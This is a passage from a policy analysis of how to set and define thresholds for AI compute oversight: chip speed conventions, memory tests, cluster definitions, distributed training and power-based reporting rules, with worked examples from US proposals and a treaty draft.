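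Specifications can be wrong, or written to stay below a limit. For certain sales of advanced chips to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) requires independent testing in the United States to verify the chip's performance. A reporting agency could reuse those results for chips on general sale. Chips that companies design for their own data centres would be harder to verify, because the company reporting them would also be the only source for their specifications. Testing a few sample chips would solve most of this problem.

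### Operations per second

A threshold in operations per second needs no reference chip, and it relates directly to the thresholds for models because speed multiplied by time gives total operations. Its weakness is that a single chip's speed can legitimately be stated in several ways. The 2024 proposal in the Federal Register specified how to treat multiply-accumulates, sparsity and theoretical maximum speed for its threshold of 10^20 operations per second, but it did not specify a numerical precision.

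An owner reaches 10^20 with about 101,000 H100s if each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, and with about 202,000 if it counts as one.

Sparsity makes a similar difference. It doubles an H100's speed, but only if the developer has arranged for two values in every group of four to be zero. Developers seldom train large models this way, so leaving sparsity out gives a more realistic figure. However, Nvidia's tables often list only the speed with sparsity, and halving it doesn't always give the speed without sparsity. At 4-bit precision, sparsity raises the speed of a GB300 rack by only a third, from 1,080 to 1,440 quadrillion operations per second.

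The table shows how many chips it takes to reach 10^20 operations per second under different conventions. The speeds are in trillions of operations per second and come from Nvidia's data sheets. The GB300 speeds are the figures for a full rack divided by its 72 GPUs.

| Convention | Speed of one H100 | H100s needed | Speed of one GB300 GPU | GB300 GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, no sparsity | 989 | 101,000 | 2,500 | 40,000 |
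| 8-bit, no sparsity | 1,979 | 50,500 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3,958 | 25,300 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 4-bit, no sparsity | no 4-bit mode | – | 15,000 | 6,700 |
| 4-bit, with sparsity | no 4-bit mode | – | 20,000 | 5,000 |

BIS excluded sparsity, so an owner of H100s would have had to report at either 50,500 or 101,000 chips, depending on the numerical precision. The range is wider for an owner of GB300 systems, from 6,700 GPUs (93 racks) to 40,000 GPUs (556 racks).

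The proposal's wording supports both ends of the range. "Theoretical maximum" suggests the fastest precision the chip offers. But the capacity must also be "for AI training", which suggests a precision that people train with. When Biden signed his order in 2023, that usually meant 16 bits. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic for training its V3 model in 8 bits, and in 2025 Nvidia researchers described training a 12-billion-parameter model in a 4-bit format. On the second reading, the number of chips that triggers a report falls as training moves to lower precision, even if nobody amends the rule.

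Older chips also produce odd results. The A100 can do 1,248 trillion 4-bit integer operations per second, and BIS gave integer operations as an example of what counts. About 80,000 A100s would reach the threshold on that basis, fewer than the number of H100s needed at 16 bits, even though the H100 is a much better chip. An owner could object that nobody trains large models in 4-bit integers, and would probably be right, but officials should not have to argue the point.

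Koopmanschap and Barten list international proposals that set limits in operations per second, but they don't state the numerical precision. One, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence above 10^17 operations per second and ban anything above 10^19. Another, by Anthony Aguirre, has limits of 10^18 and 10^20. At 16 bits, Miotti's licensing threshold is equivalent to about 101 H100s and Aguirre's lower limit to about 1,010. At 8 bits, half as many chips would reach each threshold.

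One solution is to write the threshold in TPP, which would settle the question of precision. At 16 bits, 10^20 operations per second is 1.6 billion TPP, which an owner reaches with 101,000 H100s or about 26,700 GB300 GPUs. But BIS also proposed a reporting threshold for models of 10^26 training operations, again without naming a precision. A cluster running at exactly 10^20 operations per second would reach that total in 11.6 days, while 26,700 GB300 GPUs working in 4 bits at peak speed would take about three. A somewhat smaller GB300 cluster would fall below the TPP threshold but could still complete a reportable training run.

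If hardware reports are meant to give early notice of large training runs, the hardware rule and the model rule should count operations the same way. That would mean either naming a precision in both rules, or counting every operation in full at the lowest precision commonly used for training and reviewing that choice on a fixed schedule. If the government only wants to compare owners' hardware, total processing performance (TPP) is simpler.

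Theoretical peak is the remaining convention, and BIS was right to choose it. Training runs achieve far less than peak. Meta reported reaching 38 to 43 per cent of peak 16-bit speed when training its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s. At 40 per cent, a cluster at the BIS threshold would achieve 4 × 10^19 operations per second. But achieved speed depends on the model, the software and the network, so an owner could cross a threshold based on it by installing a software update, or stay below the threshold by running the hardware badly. A regulator worried about clusters that achieve 10^20 in practice can set the peak threshold at 2.5 × 10^20 without having to inspect logs.

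### Counting the work done in training

Scher and colleagues do specify a precision for training runs. Their draft would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. Developers would count either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the number of operations in the format they used, "whichever is higher".

The draft doesn't explain how to convert between formats, but the natural method is by bit length, as in TPP. A run of 10^22 8-bit operations is equivalent to 5 × 10^21 16-bit ones. The actual total is higher, so the run counts as 10^22. A run of 10^22 32-bit operations counts as 2 × 10^22, its 16-bit equivalent. It makes sense that using fewer bits doesn't lower the count, because a developer who switches from 16 to 8 bits usually gets a model nearly as good from the same number of operations. Halving the count would let the developer train a much stronger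 model under the same limit.

For hardware, the same draft uses H100-equivalents, where an 8-bit operation is worth only half a 16-bit one. The difference affects how much time the draft's hardware limit buys. Its authors want to keep unmonitored clusters too slow for a banned training run, and they set the limit at 16 H100-equivalents. They assume that someone trains in 8 bits at half of peak speed:

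16 × 1,979 trillion × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second

At that rate, a run on unmonitored chips could reach the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, but would take about two years to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP.

Newer chips shorten the two years. Four GB300 GPUs stay just below 16 H100-equivalents when measured by TPP. Training in 4 bits at half of peak speed, they would do 3 × 10^16 operations per second and reach 10^24 operations in about 13 months. If the limit used 16-bit speed instead, six GPUs would fit under it and reach 10^24 in less than nine months. Half of peak speed is optimistic for 4-bit training today, so these times are lower bounds. Unless someone adjusts the hardware limit, it will give less protection with each generation of chips that speeds up low-precision arithmetic more than other arithmetic.

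### What peak speed leaves out

All three units ignore memory, and a chip can only calculate as fast as its memory supplies it with numbers. An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second but can read only about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory, so it has to do roughly 295 operations for every byte it reads to run at full speed. Training comes reasonably close to that speed because the chip processes many examples together and reuses each number it reads.

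When a chip runs a model for a single user, its output is limited by how fast it reads memory, not by its peak operations per second. To produce each token (a word or part of one), the chip has to read all the model's weights, and it does only about two operations with each weight. A model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 can read that much about 48 times per second, so it produces at most 48 tokens per second. The H20 has only 15 per cent of the H100's peak arithmetic speed, but it reads 4 trillion bytes per second and could produce up to 57 tokens per second.

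Companies that run models commercially serve many users at once. This lets the chip use each weight for many calculations per read from memory, and the H100 then regains its lead. Peak speed ranks the two chips correctly for training and large commercial services, but not for services with few simultaneous users.

Slow network links also delay training, because chips that share a run have to exchange results constantly and sit idle while they wait. Two clusters with the same peak speed can therefore finish the same run weeks apart. Drafters usually address this by requiring a minimum connection speed before they group machines together, without changing the unit of operations per second.

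Scher and colleagues set two limits, the speed of 16 H100s and 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The table shows how many chips of each type it takes to exceed each limit, with speed measured in TPP.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips to exceed the speed limit | Chips to exceed the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 17 | 17 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 17 | 10 |
| Nvidia H20 | 96 GB | 107 | 14 |
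| Nvidia GB300 GPU | 288 GB | 5 | 5 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 48 | 54 |

The memory test makes the most difference for the H20. Under the speed test alone, someone could keep 106 H20s unmonitored, with over 10,000 gigabytes of memory in total. The memory test reduces the number of chips to 13. It also makes the dispute over how to score a GB300 GPU irrelevant, at least at this threshold, because a fifth GPU puts the total over the memory limit whichever definition of an H100-equivalent applies.

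The test is meant to prevent people from splitting a secret training run among several groups of chips, each small enough to escape monitoring. In the simplest version, every group holds a complete copy of the model. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so 1,280 gigabytes can hold at most 80 billion parameters, while the 106 H20s could hold more than 600 billion. Someone could get around the limit by dividing the model between groups, or by moving data in and out of slower memory, but both make training slower and more complicated.

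The test can also cover machines that pose no risk. Apple sells laptops with 128 gigabytes of memory shared by the main and graphics processors. The draft doesn't specify whether this counts as accelerator memory. If it does, eleven of these laptops in one office would exceed 1,280 gigabytes, although together they are slower than a single H100. A minimum speed per chip would exclude them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 policy on sales to China limits memory bandwidth. Bandwidth is the better measure of how quickly a chip can run a model, while memory capacity is the better measure of how large a model a group of chips can train. A chip can be high on one measure and low on the other, so a drafter who wants a memory test has to decide whether the rule is about running models or training them.

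Scher and colleagues still treat speed as the main measure, arguing that operations per second are the most relevant way to compare chip designs and that memory and other features matter less overall. They don't offer measurements to support this, and the H20 is a fair counterexample for running models. Their stronger argument is that the draft limits training by total operations, and the only way to keep someone below a total is to limit the speed, the time or both. Limiting memory can't guarantee this, because very fast chips with little memory can still perform a great many operations.

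If a rule is about training, a memory test is worthwhile mainly at low thresholds. Around 16 H100s, an owner can stay below the speed limit by choosing chips with unusual proportions of speed and memory. An owner gains much less from this at 10^20 operations per second, because a cluster of 101,000 H100s already has about 8 million gigabytes of memory, many times what any known model needs. If the rule is about running models, however, a threshold of 10^20 would miss a cluster of about 85,000 H20s, which would match the H100 cluster's memory bandwidth with only about an eighth of its peak speed.

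## When separate machines count as one concentration

A threshold applies to a total, so a rule has to specify which chips to add together. A place test adds up the chips in one building or on one campus. A network test adds up the chips in machines connected by fast enough links, wherever the machines are. An ownership or control test adds up all the chips one company owns or has the right to use, including chips it hasn't installed.

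These tests can give very different totals for the same hardware. Halden, a hypothetical company, has H100s at three sites and in a warehouse.

| Location | H100s | Connection | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 60,000 | dedicated fibre to Site B | Halden |
| Site B | 50,000 | dedicated fibre to Site A | Halden |
| Site C | 25,000 | ordinary internet connection | a leasing company |
| Warehouse | 20,000 | none | Halden |

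At 16-bit precision, the threshold of 10^20 operations per second equals the output of about 101,000 H100s. Halden is below the threshold under the place test and above it under the others.

| Test | Largest total | Chips included | Above 101,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same place | 60,000 | Site A | no |
| Same network | 110,000 | Sites A and B | yes |
| Same owner | 130,000 | Sites A and B, warehouse | yes |
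| Same controller | 155,000 | everything | yes |

The network total is the best guide to the largest training run Halden could start today. The control total is a better guide to next year, when Halden may have installed the boxed chips and bought a faster link to Site C. The place total would be easiest for an inspector to check, since all the chips it counts are in one place.

If a rule covers anyone who "owns or controls" chips, the 25,000 at Site C count towards both Halden's total and the leasing company's. This double counting does little harm if the reports give locations or serial numbers, because the agency can then remove the duplicates. Under a place test, a building's chips can exceed the threshold even if no firm's chips there do. For example, if other firms keep 80,000 H100s in the same building as Site C, the building holds 105,000.

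### Three wordings compared

President Biden's order counted machines as one concentration only if they were in a single datacenter and connected by a network faster than 100 Gbit/s. The BIS proposal in the Federal Register dropped the location requirement, which broadened the rule, and raised the minimum speed to 300 Gbit/s, which narrowed it. The proposal gave no reason for either change.

In both texts, only links above the minimum speed count towards the chain that makes machines "transitively connected". Picture four machines in a row, with the speed of each link in Gbit/s:

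A –400– B –400– C –200– D

Under the BIS wording, machines belong to the same group if an unbroken path of links faster than 300 Gbit/s connects them. A, B and C form one group, and D is on its own. At the order's minimum of 100 Gbit/s, all four belong together.

Machines in a real cluster usually connect to switches rather than directly to each other. Neither text says whether a path may run through a switch, but it surely must, or hardly any large cluster would qualify. It is less clear whether the minimum speed applies to each port or to a machine's ports combined. Nvidia's standard A100 server has eight ports of 200 Gbit/s for training traffic. A cluster of these servers qualifies under both the order and the BIS proposal if the ports are combined, but only under the order if each port must meet the minimum.

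A transitive test can also group hardware that would work together very badly. Suppose one 400 Gbit/s cable links two halls with 50,000 chips each. The halls count as one cluster, but if every chip in one hall sent data to the other at once, each would get 8 Mbit/s, which is slower than many home internet connections. A more accurate test would compare the link's capacity with the amount of hardware on either side, but owners would find that harder to calculate, and the result would change whenever someone added chips.

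Scher and colleagues count chips as a networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions: they are physically in the same place, the total bandwidth between separate machines exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or they are "networked to perform workloads together". They chose 25 Gbit/s because internet connections outside data centres are slower than that. The third condition has no minimum speed, so it covers machines that train a model together over a slow connection. But an inspector can't check it by examining the equipment, because it depends on what the machines are doing.

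The draft also loosely defines a covered chip cluster as "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. Read literally, this would cover 17 H100s in 17 different cities. That can't be the intended meaning, because another article lets small lots stay unmonitored provided nobody aggregates or networks them into a covered cluster. A final text should say that the chips in a set must share a location or be connected.

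### Four hard cases

The table applies the three wordings to hardware that is hard to group. The two halls hold 60,000 H100s each, and the cloud region has 150,000 across three data centres.

| Case | Executive order | BIS proposal | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 boxed H100s in a warehouse | not a cluster | not a cluster, but plans to install them may count | covered |
| Two halls joined by fibre | depends on the meaning of "single datacenter" | one cluster if the fibre is fast enough | covered |
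| One rack of 72 GB200 GPUs | connected, but too small | connected, but too small | covered |
| Cloud region with a thousand customers | three groups of about 50,000 | one cluster if the links are fast enough | covered |

The order's technical conditions described machines that were already connected, but it applied to anyone possessing a "potential" large cluster, which a lawyer might stretch to cover chips still in boxes. BIS addressed this by asking companies to report clusters they planned to acquire or develop within six months. A company with 90,000 installed H100s would have had to notify BIS if it planned to add 20,000 from its warehouse within that period, but not if it was keeping them as spares.

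Six months is a reasonable period for a national rule. xAI said it built its first Memphis cluster, with 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days, so a shorter period could let a large cluster appear between one report and the next. A treaty can't rely on declared plans, because the most worrying owners would not declare them. The MIRI draft therefore counts the boxed chips simply because they are in the same place, and 17 H100s in a warehouse are enough.

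The industry uses "data centre" for both a building and a campus. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), which announces a new AI facility near Atlanta, calls the place "datacenters" in one sentence and a "datacenter" in the next. Under Biden's order, two halls with 60,000 H100s each would have been either one cluster of 120,000, above the threshold, or two clusters below it, depending on which meaning applied. A drafter who wants a test based on location could count all buildings within a stated distance as one site. Some pairs of buildings would always fall just outside that distance, but owners would know whether theirs counted as one site.

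The BIS wording refers to "data center networking". The owner of two distant sites could argue that this excludes the long-distance fibre between them, which the industry usually calls a wide area network. If BIS meant to cover separate sites, "any network link" would have been safer.

A single GB200 rack easily passes any network test, since Microsoft gives the bandwidth between its GPUs as 1.8 terabytes per second, or 14,400 Gbit/s. Whether it counts therefore depends only on its size. It is equivalent to about 182 H100s, more than eleven times the MIRI threshold, and the draft lists this type of rack as an example of a covered cluster. The draft also lists three servers with eight H100s each in one building, whether or not a cable connects them. Two such servers are not covered, because they have exactly 16 H100s and the capacity must be greater than 16.

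**The cloud region.** The region's total of 150,000 chips belongs in a report about who could train a frontier model, even if nobody trains a model on all of them and the average customer has 150. As leases end, the provider could offer most of the region to one customer. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* contrasts ordinary cloud data centres, which run millions of separate applications for different customers, with Microsoft's new sites for single, very large AI jobs, but the same hardware can often do either. A rule about who is training a frontier model would need each customer's total instead.

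Under the MIRI draft, ownership does not affect whether machines count as one cluster. Seventeen unrelated tenants with one H100 each in the same building make up a covered cluster. This works because the draft places the duty on governments, whereas a national rule has to require one of the tenants, or the landlord, to file.

### Training across several sites

When Biden signed his order, developers usually trained a large model in one data centre or a few, but there were already exceptions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reports that Google trained its first Gemini models across multiple data centres, and that its own networks were fast enough for the usual training method, which keeps all the chips synchronised.

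*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that several AI laboratories now train across more than one data centre, largely because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. According to the technical notes in *Multicluster training*, OpenAI confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 this way. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that Google split Gemini 2.5's training between nearby buildings, and that Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

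Microsoft has built a network for this purpose, joining its Atlanta facility to one in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away according to GeekWire, with fibre reserved for AI work. Microsoft said that large training jobs were outgrowing the power and space of any single facility, and that it had laid over 120,000 miles of new fibre across the United States in a year. *Multicluster training* quotes Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, as putting the network's capacity at up to 400 terabits per second. That is more than 1,300 times the BIS minimum, although the figure is for the whole network rather than one machine's link. Microsoft's announcement doesn't report a finished model trained across both sites.

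Epoch AI worked out whether the same approach could support a much larger run, using 10 gigawatts of power at 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would process its share of a batch of training data, and the sites would then combine their results before starting the next batch. Epoch AI estimated that processing each batch would take about 4.8 seconds and allowed a quarter of a second for combining the results.

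The sites would be on a fibre network 4,800 kilometres long, which a signal crosses in 24 milliseconds. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, or about 1.15 × 10^15 bits at 16 bits per parameter, which would take 0.19 seconds to send over a link of 6 × 10^15 bits per second. With the signal's travel time, the exchange would take about 0.22 seconds, so a 100-day run would take at most five days longer than at a single site.

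That speed is 20,000 times the BIS minimum, but Epoch AI priced the fibre for the link at about $290 million and the switches at $120 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. It still expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get the power. Splitting a run adds engineering work and more links that can fail, and requires permits in several places.

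A single-site rule with a threshold of 10^20 operations per second would cover all 23 sites in Epoch AI's plan for distributed training. The smallest site has room for about 1,530 racks of 72 GPUs, or about 110,000 GPUs, with a combined speed of about 2.8 × 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit precision. The agency would receive 23 reports instead of one, and might not learn that the sites could work on the same model unless it asked about links to other sites. The single-site condition is a bigger problem when each site is below the threshold.

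### Training with less bandwidth

The network test has its own weakness, because newer training methods let each site work alone for longer before exchanging results, so they need much less communication between sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions with links of only 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Even the MIRI draft's threshold of 25 Gbit/s would miss such links, though its clause on machines "networked to perform workloads together" would still apply.

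In the team's simulation of eight data centres, a conventional training method needed 198 Gbit/s between sites, while the new method needed 0.84 Gbit/s. Even the conventional figure is below the BIS minimum of 300 Gbit/s, so raising the minimum from 100 may have excluded some links fast enough for conventional training across sites. In real experiments, models trained by the two methods had almost the same average score, 64.1 per cent with the new method and 64.4 per cent with the conventional one.

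But a model with 12 billion parameters is small, and the losses may grow with the number of sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites research on an earlier version of the method, which found that going from one group of machines to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the computation. Epoch AI extended that trend to 10,000 groups and estimated that a developer would need six times as much computation for the same result.

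The most alarming possibility is that thousands of small owners could pool their machines over the internet, leaving no one with a concentration to report. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researcher Ege Erdil called frontier training on a network of ordinary computers almost impossible. Epoch AI was more optimistic about the technology but doubted that such projects could gather enough chips. As of December 2025, the projects' largest models had been trained with about a thousandth of the computation used for the largest models of the time. Although the computation in these projects had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, Epoch AI didn't expect them to catch up this decade.

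Drafters therefore have little reason to abandon network tests because of volunteers with gaming cards. A more realistic gap is that the tests could miss a single company or government with several medium-sized data centres and modest links between them. Lowering the minimum speed would not close this gap for long. If the minimum fell below a few Gbit/s, the test would count almost any two data centres in the world as one concentration, and the only useful limit left would be who controls them.

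Scher and Thiergart suggest that owners could limit bandwidth to show that their machines can't take part in a larger training run. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but a very slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry the text of a model's answers, but not the much larger volume of data that training requires. A reporting rule could let owners exclude hardware limited in this way if an inspector had checked the limit. But each time training methods improved to need less communication, the rule would have to lower the permitted speed, leaving less bandwidth for ordinary use.

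### Tracking chips or sites

If several small sites can work as one, it may be better to track the chips than the buildings. Scher and Thiergart make this case for international agreements, where the potential violator is a well-funded state.

Their main concern is that inspectors might not find the sites. A run that needs 100,000 H100s could use 20 data centres with 5,000 each, and they think a state could probably hide each one. Such a site needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and around 500 data centres in the world already had more than 10 megawatts. They allow that a split run could be less efficient, but argue that a state willing to break a treaty would accept some loss, and they give 30 per cent as an example of a penalty it could tolerate.

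They also argue that data centres are the wrong target. More than 80 per cent of the electricity data centres used in 2024 went to work other than AI. A rule covering every data centre above 5 megawatts would send inspectors to hundreds of sites without AI chips, including some that run governments' classified networks, and the inspectors would still have to look for the chips. AI chips come from fewer than 20 factories, so a register could begin there.

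The reply is that the largest sites are hard to hide and inspectors can visit them. In a paper published a year later with the same lead author, Scher and colleagues judge that data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites below 100 to be quite difficult to find. These judgements are not based on tests, but public evidence supports them for the largest sites. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database built from satellite images and permits, covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. That is well above the 15 per cent of chips that Koopmanschap and Barten reported for Epoch AI's catalogue. In November, Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American site.

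Researchers did all this without legal powers, so an agency that can demand records should do better, at least where owners obey the law. But more than half of the capacity is still outside the database and is probably spread over many smaller sites. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that even the largest data centres each held less than 2 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity.

Scher and Thiergart accept that the two methods work best together. They want agreements to monitor both chips and construction, but concede that tracking data centres may be enough for domestic regulation, where the parties being monitored are less hostile. They also recommend that large providers report the locations of their AI data centres to domestic regulators, with a lower threshold than in Biden's order and inspections to check the reports.

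The later treaty draft goes further and would require governments to put covered clusters in declared facilities that inspectors can monitor. These facilities might, for example, have to be within 12 hours' travel of an international airport. If the chips were in too many places to monitor, governments would have to consolidate them. The owner of a small cluster could keep ownership after the move and use it remotely. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does inspections on this scale, monitoring over 700 declared nuclear facilities.

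The simplest national reporting rule would base the duty to report on the total hardware a company controls, and require the report to list each site, its chips and the links between sites. The agency could then calculate totals by location and by network, and nobody would have to decide in advance whether two halls count as one data centre. Some companies would have to report even though their chips are too scattered for a large training run, but the agency could identify them from their first report.

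### Clauses against splitting

Owners could divide their hardware to stay below a threshold, so Scher and colleagues include clauses to forbid this. Governments may not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to avoid declaring a cluster or to remove a cluster from coverage. Small lots of chips may stay outside declared facilities only if nobody combines them into a covered cluster, rotates them among sites to defeat monitoring, or uses them for prohibited training. Governments must also make reasonable efforts to monitor chip sales so that they notice when someone assembles a new cluster.

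These clauses bind governments, and each country would need its own law to apply them to companies. That law would have to deal with motive, because a company might move half its chips to another state for cheaper electricity and drop below the threshold at the original site without trying to avoid a report. If the law forbids only moves made to avoid reporting, the agency has to prove intent, but if it forbids every move that brings a site below the threshold, it catches ordinary business decisions too.

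Banking law deals with a similar problem. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime to break up a transaction to avoid the report. Scher and Thiergart note that earlier researchers borrowed this idea from finance and called the AI equivalent "structured training". Banks must also add together cash deposits made on the same day if they know the deposits are for the same person, whatever the reason for making them separately.

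The BIS proposal had no clause against splitting a cluster to avoid reporting. Its network test prevented some splitting, because moving machines to another building made no difference if the fast link remained. But the text didn't say whether a company had to possess the whole cluster before it had to report. Two joint venture partners who each owned half of a connected cluster of 120,000 H100s could both have concluded in good faith that they had nothing to report. A rule that adds together the chips of parent companies, subsidiaries and joint ventures would settle that case and leave far fewer gaps for an anti-avoidance clause to cover.

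## Power draw as the measure

A rule that counts chips or adds up their speeds depends on someone knowing which chips a site holds. A power threshold avoids that problem because it is based on how much electricity the site uses or could use. Utilities meter electricity, and owners usually have to arrange for it long before the chips arrive. Several data centre reporting rules already use power thresholds, although mainly to address concerns about power grids and the environment, not AI chips.

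Power is the rate at which energy is used, so a site that draws 50 megawatts (MW) for an hour uses 50 megawatt-hours of energy. The Tom's Hardware headline *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity* gives an amount of energy in a unit of power. The article gives the figure as 82 terawatt-hours over a year, an average draw of about 9,400 MW. Eighty-two terawatts would be roughly four times the rate at which humanity uses energy.

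### What a megawatt figure can refer to

A data centre's IT load is the power its computing equipment uses. The whole facility draws more, because it also runs a cooling system and loses some electricity in transformers and backup equipment. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A site with a PUE of 1.25 uses a quarter more electricity than its computing equipment does.

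Both figures can describe what the equipment actually draws, what it would draw at its rated maximum, or what the building could support. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) defines the last two separately. "Installed information technology power demand" is the sum of the nominal demand of the equipment in the computer rooms. "Rated information technology load" is the most that the building's power and cooling systems can handle, so an empty hall has a rated load but no installed demand.

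The owner of a hypothetical site designed it for 52 MW of computing equipment. The installed equipment has a nominal demand of 44 MW and draws 38 MW at its busiest. The site's PUE is 1.25. The utility has agreed to supply up to 45 MW, and gas turbines on the site can supply another 20 MW.

| Quantity | Where the figure comes from | MW | Above 50 MW? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak IT load | meters on the computing equipment | 38 | no |
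| Installed IT demand | equipment ratings, added up | 44 | no |
| Contracted grid capacity | agreement with the utility | 45 | no |
| Peak facility load | meters on the grid connection and turbines | 47.5 | no |
| Rated IT load | design documents | 52 | yes |
| Rated facility capacity | design documents | 65 | yes |

Two bills in the U.S. Congress use a 50 MW threshold, but only one would cover this site. H.R. 8033, a bill about electricity rates, covers groups of facilities with a combined "peak electricity demand" above 50 MW, so it would not cover the site. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026) applies if either the "maximum rated power capacity" or the "total peak power load" is above 50 MW, so the site's rated capacity of 65 MW would qualify it.

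Peak load also changes without any change in the hardware. If all the installed equipment reached its nominal demand during a busy week, the facility would draw 55 MW and cross a peak-load threshold. Rated capacity is steadier, and the owner knows it before the site opens, but it can greatly overstate how much hardware is inside.

Contracted capacity depends on the deal with the utility. Requested capacity, which a developer asks for before signing a contract, is even less reliable. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) reports that ERCOT, which operates the main Texas grid, provisionally accepted 362 large consumers into a study of new connections. Together they had requested 191.8 gigawatts, about double the state's record demand. ERCOT left out another 373 projects that wanted more than 300 gigawatts. It has since started asking developers for leases, deeds and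 permits to find out which projects are real.

### From megawatts to chips

Converting power into chips takes three steps. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, according to Nvidia's specifications. It also needs a server around it, and Nvidia lists a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for its standard server with eight H100s. That is 1,275 watts per chip. The extra 575 watts runs the main processors, memory, network cards and fans. Cooling and electrical losses come on top. At a PUE of 1.25, which is a reasonable assumption for a large modern site, the total is about 1,594 watts per chip:

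10.2 kW ÷ 8 × 1.25 = 1.59 kW

A 10 MW facility can therefore run about 6,270 H100s at full power, and 10,000 H100s need about 16 MW. Switches and storage between the servers would add a few per cent to the power needed.

The published rule of thumb assumes less power per H100. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 1,000 watts each. The chip itself accounts for 700 watts, which leaves only 300 for the rest of the server and all the cooling. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of 6 MW for 5,000 H100s works out at 1,200 watts each. Part of the gap may arise because servers rarely draw their full rating. Ten thousand H100s would draw 10 MW if their servers ran at about 63 per cent of maximum power. The rule of thumb is adequate for roughly estimating the size of a hidden site, but it is too imprecise for deciding who has to file a report, because an owner with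 8,000 H100s could be on either side of a 10 MW line.

Newer systems draw more power per chip but do more computation per watt. A GPU in Nvidia's GB300 rack draws up to 1,400 watts, and a full rack of 72 needs about 140 kilowatts.

| Step | H100 | GB300 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Chip alone | 0.70 kW | 1.40 kW |
| With its share of the server or rack | 1.28 kW | 1.94 kW |
| With cooling and losses (PUE 1.25) | 1.59 kW | 2.43 kW |
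| Chips in a 10 MW facility | 6,270 | 4,110 |
| H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed | 6,270 | 10,400 |
| H100-equivalents by TPP | 6,270 | 15,600 |

For GB300 systems, the rule of thumb is nearly exact if performance is measured by 16-bit speed, but much too low if it is measured by total processing performance (TPP). A fixed megawatt threshold also corresponds to more computing capacity with each generation of chips.

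The threshold in President Biden's order, 10^20 operations per second, corresponds to about 161 MW of H100s at 16-bit precision. GB300 systems reach it at about 97 MW, or 65 MW if the threshold is written in TPP.

Cooling also affects how many chips a facility can power. A 10 MW facility can power about 7,130 H100s at a PUE of 1.1, but about 5,230 at a PUE of 1.5. A rule based on IT load removes this source of error, since two owners with identical computers get the same figure whatever their climate or cooling system.

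### Power thresholds in law

The main reporting thresholds range from 0.5 MW to 50 MW, and they do not all measure the same quantity. Texas has also run a one-off survey.

| Rule | Threshold | Purpose | Duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2024/1364 | 500 kW of installed IT demand | rating data centres' sustainability | operators report every year to a European database | in force |
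| Form EIA-872, United States | 1 MW of IT design capacity | national energy statistics | yearly survey | proposed |
| AB 1577, California | 10 MW of "electrical capacity" | energy planning | operators report when a site starts up and at least yearly after that | signed |
| Texas data centre audit | 25 MW requested from the grid | effects on power, water and communities | one-off survey | nearly complete |
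| AI Environmental Impacts Act, United States | more than 50 MW of rated capacity or peak load | measuring environmental effects | operators report every year to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | in committee |

The EU threshold is equivalent to about 390 H100s running at full power. The survey's 1 MW is equivalent to about 780, which happens to be close to the 758 H100s in the export rule on remote access. California's threshold is equivalent to about 6,270 H100s if "electrical capacity" refers to the whole facility, and the federal bill's to about 31,400.

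The EU regulation first required operators to report by September 15, 2024, then by May 15, 2025, and every year after that. They must report the installed IT demand. If they can't determine it, they may report the rated load instead, but must say which figure they used. The hypothetical site could therefore report either 44 or 52 MW. A March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) proposed amendments as part of the EU's rating scheme for data centres. The EU's legal database lists the 2024 regulation as in force but changed, so operators should check the amended text before relying on the 2024 wording.

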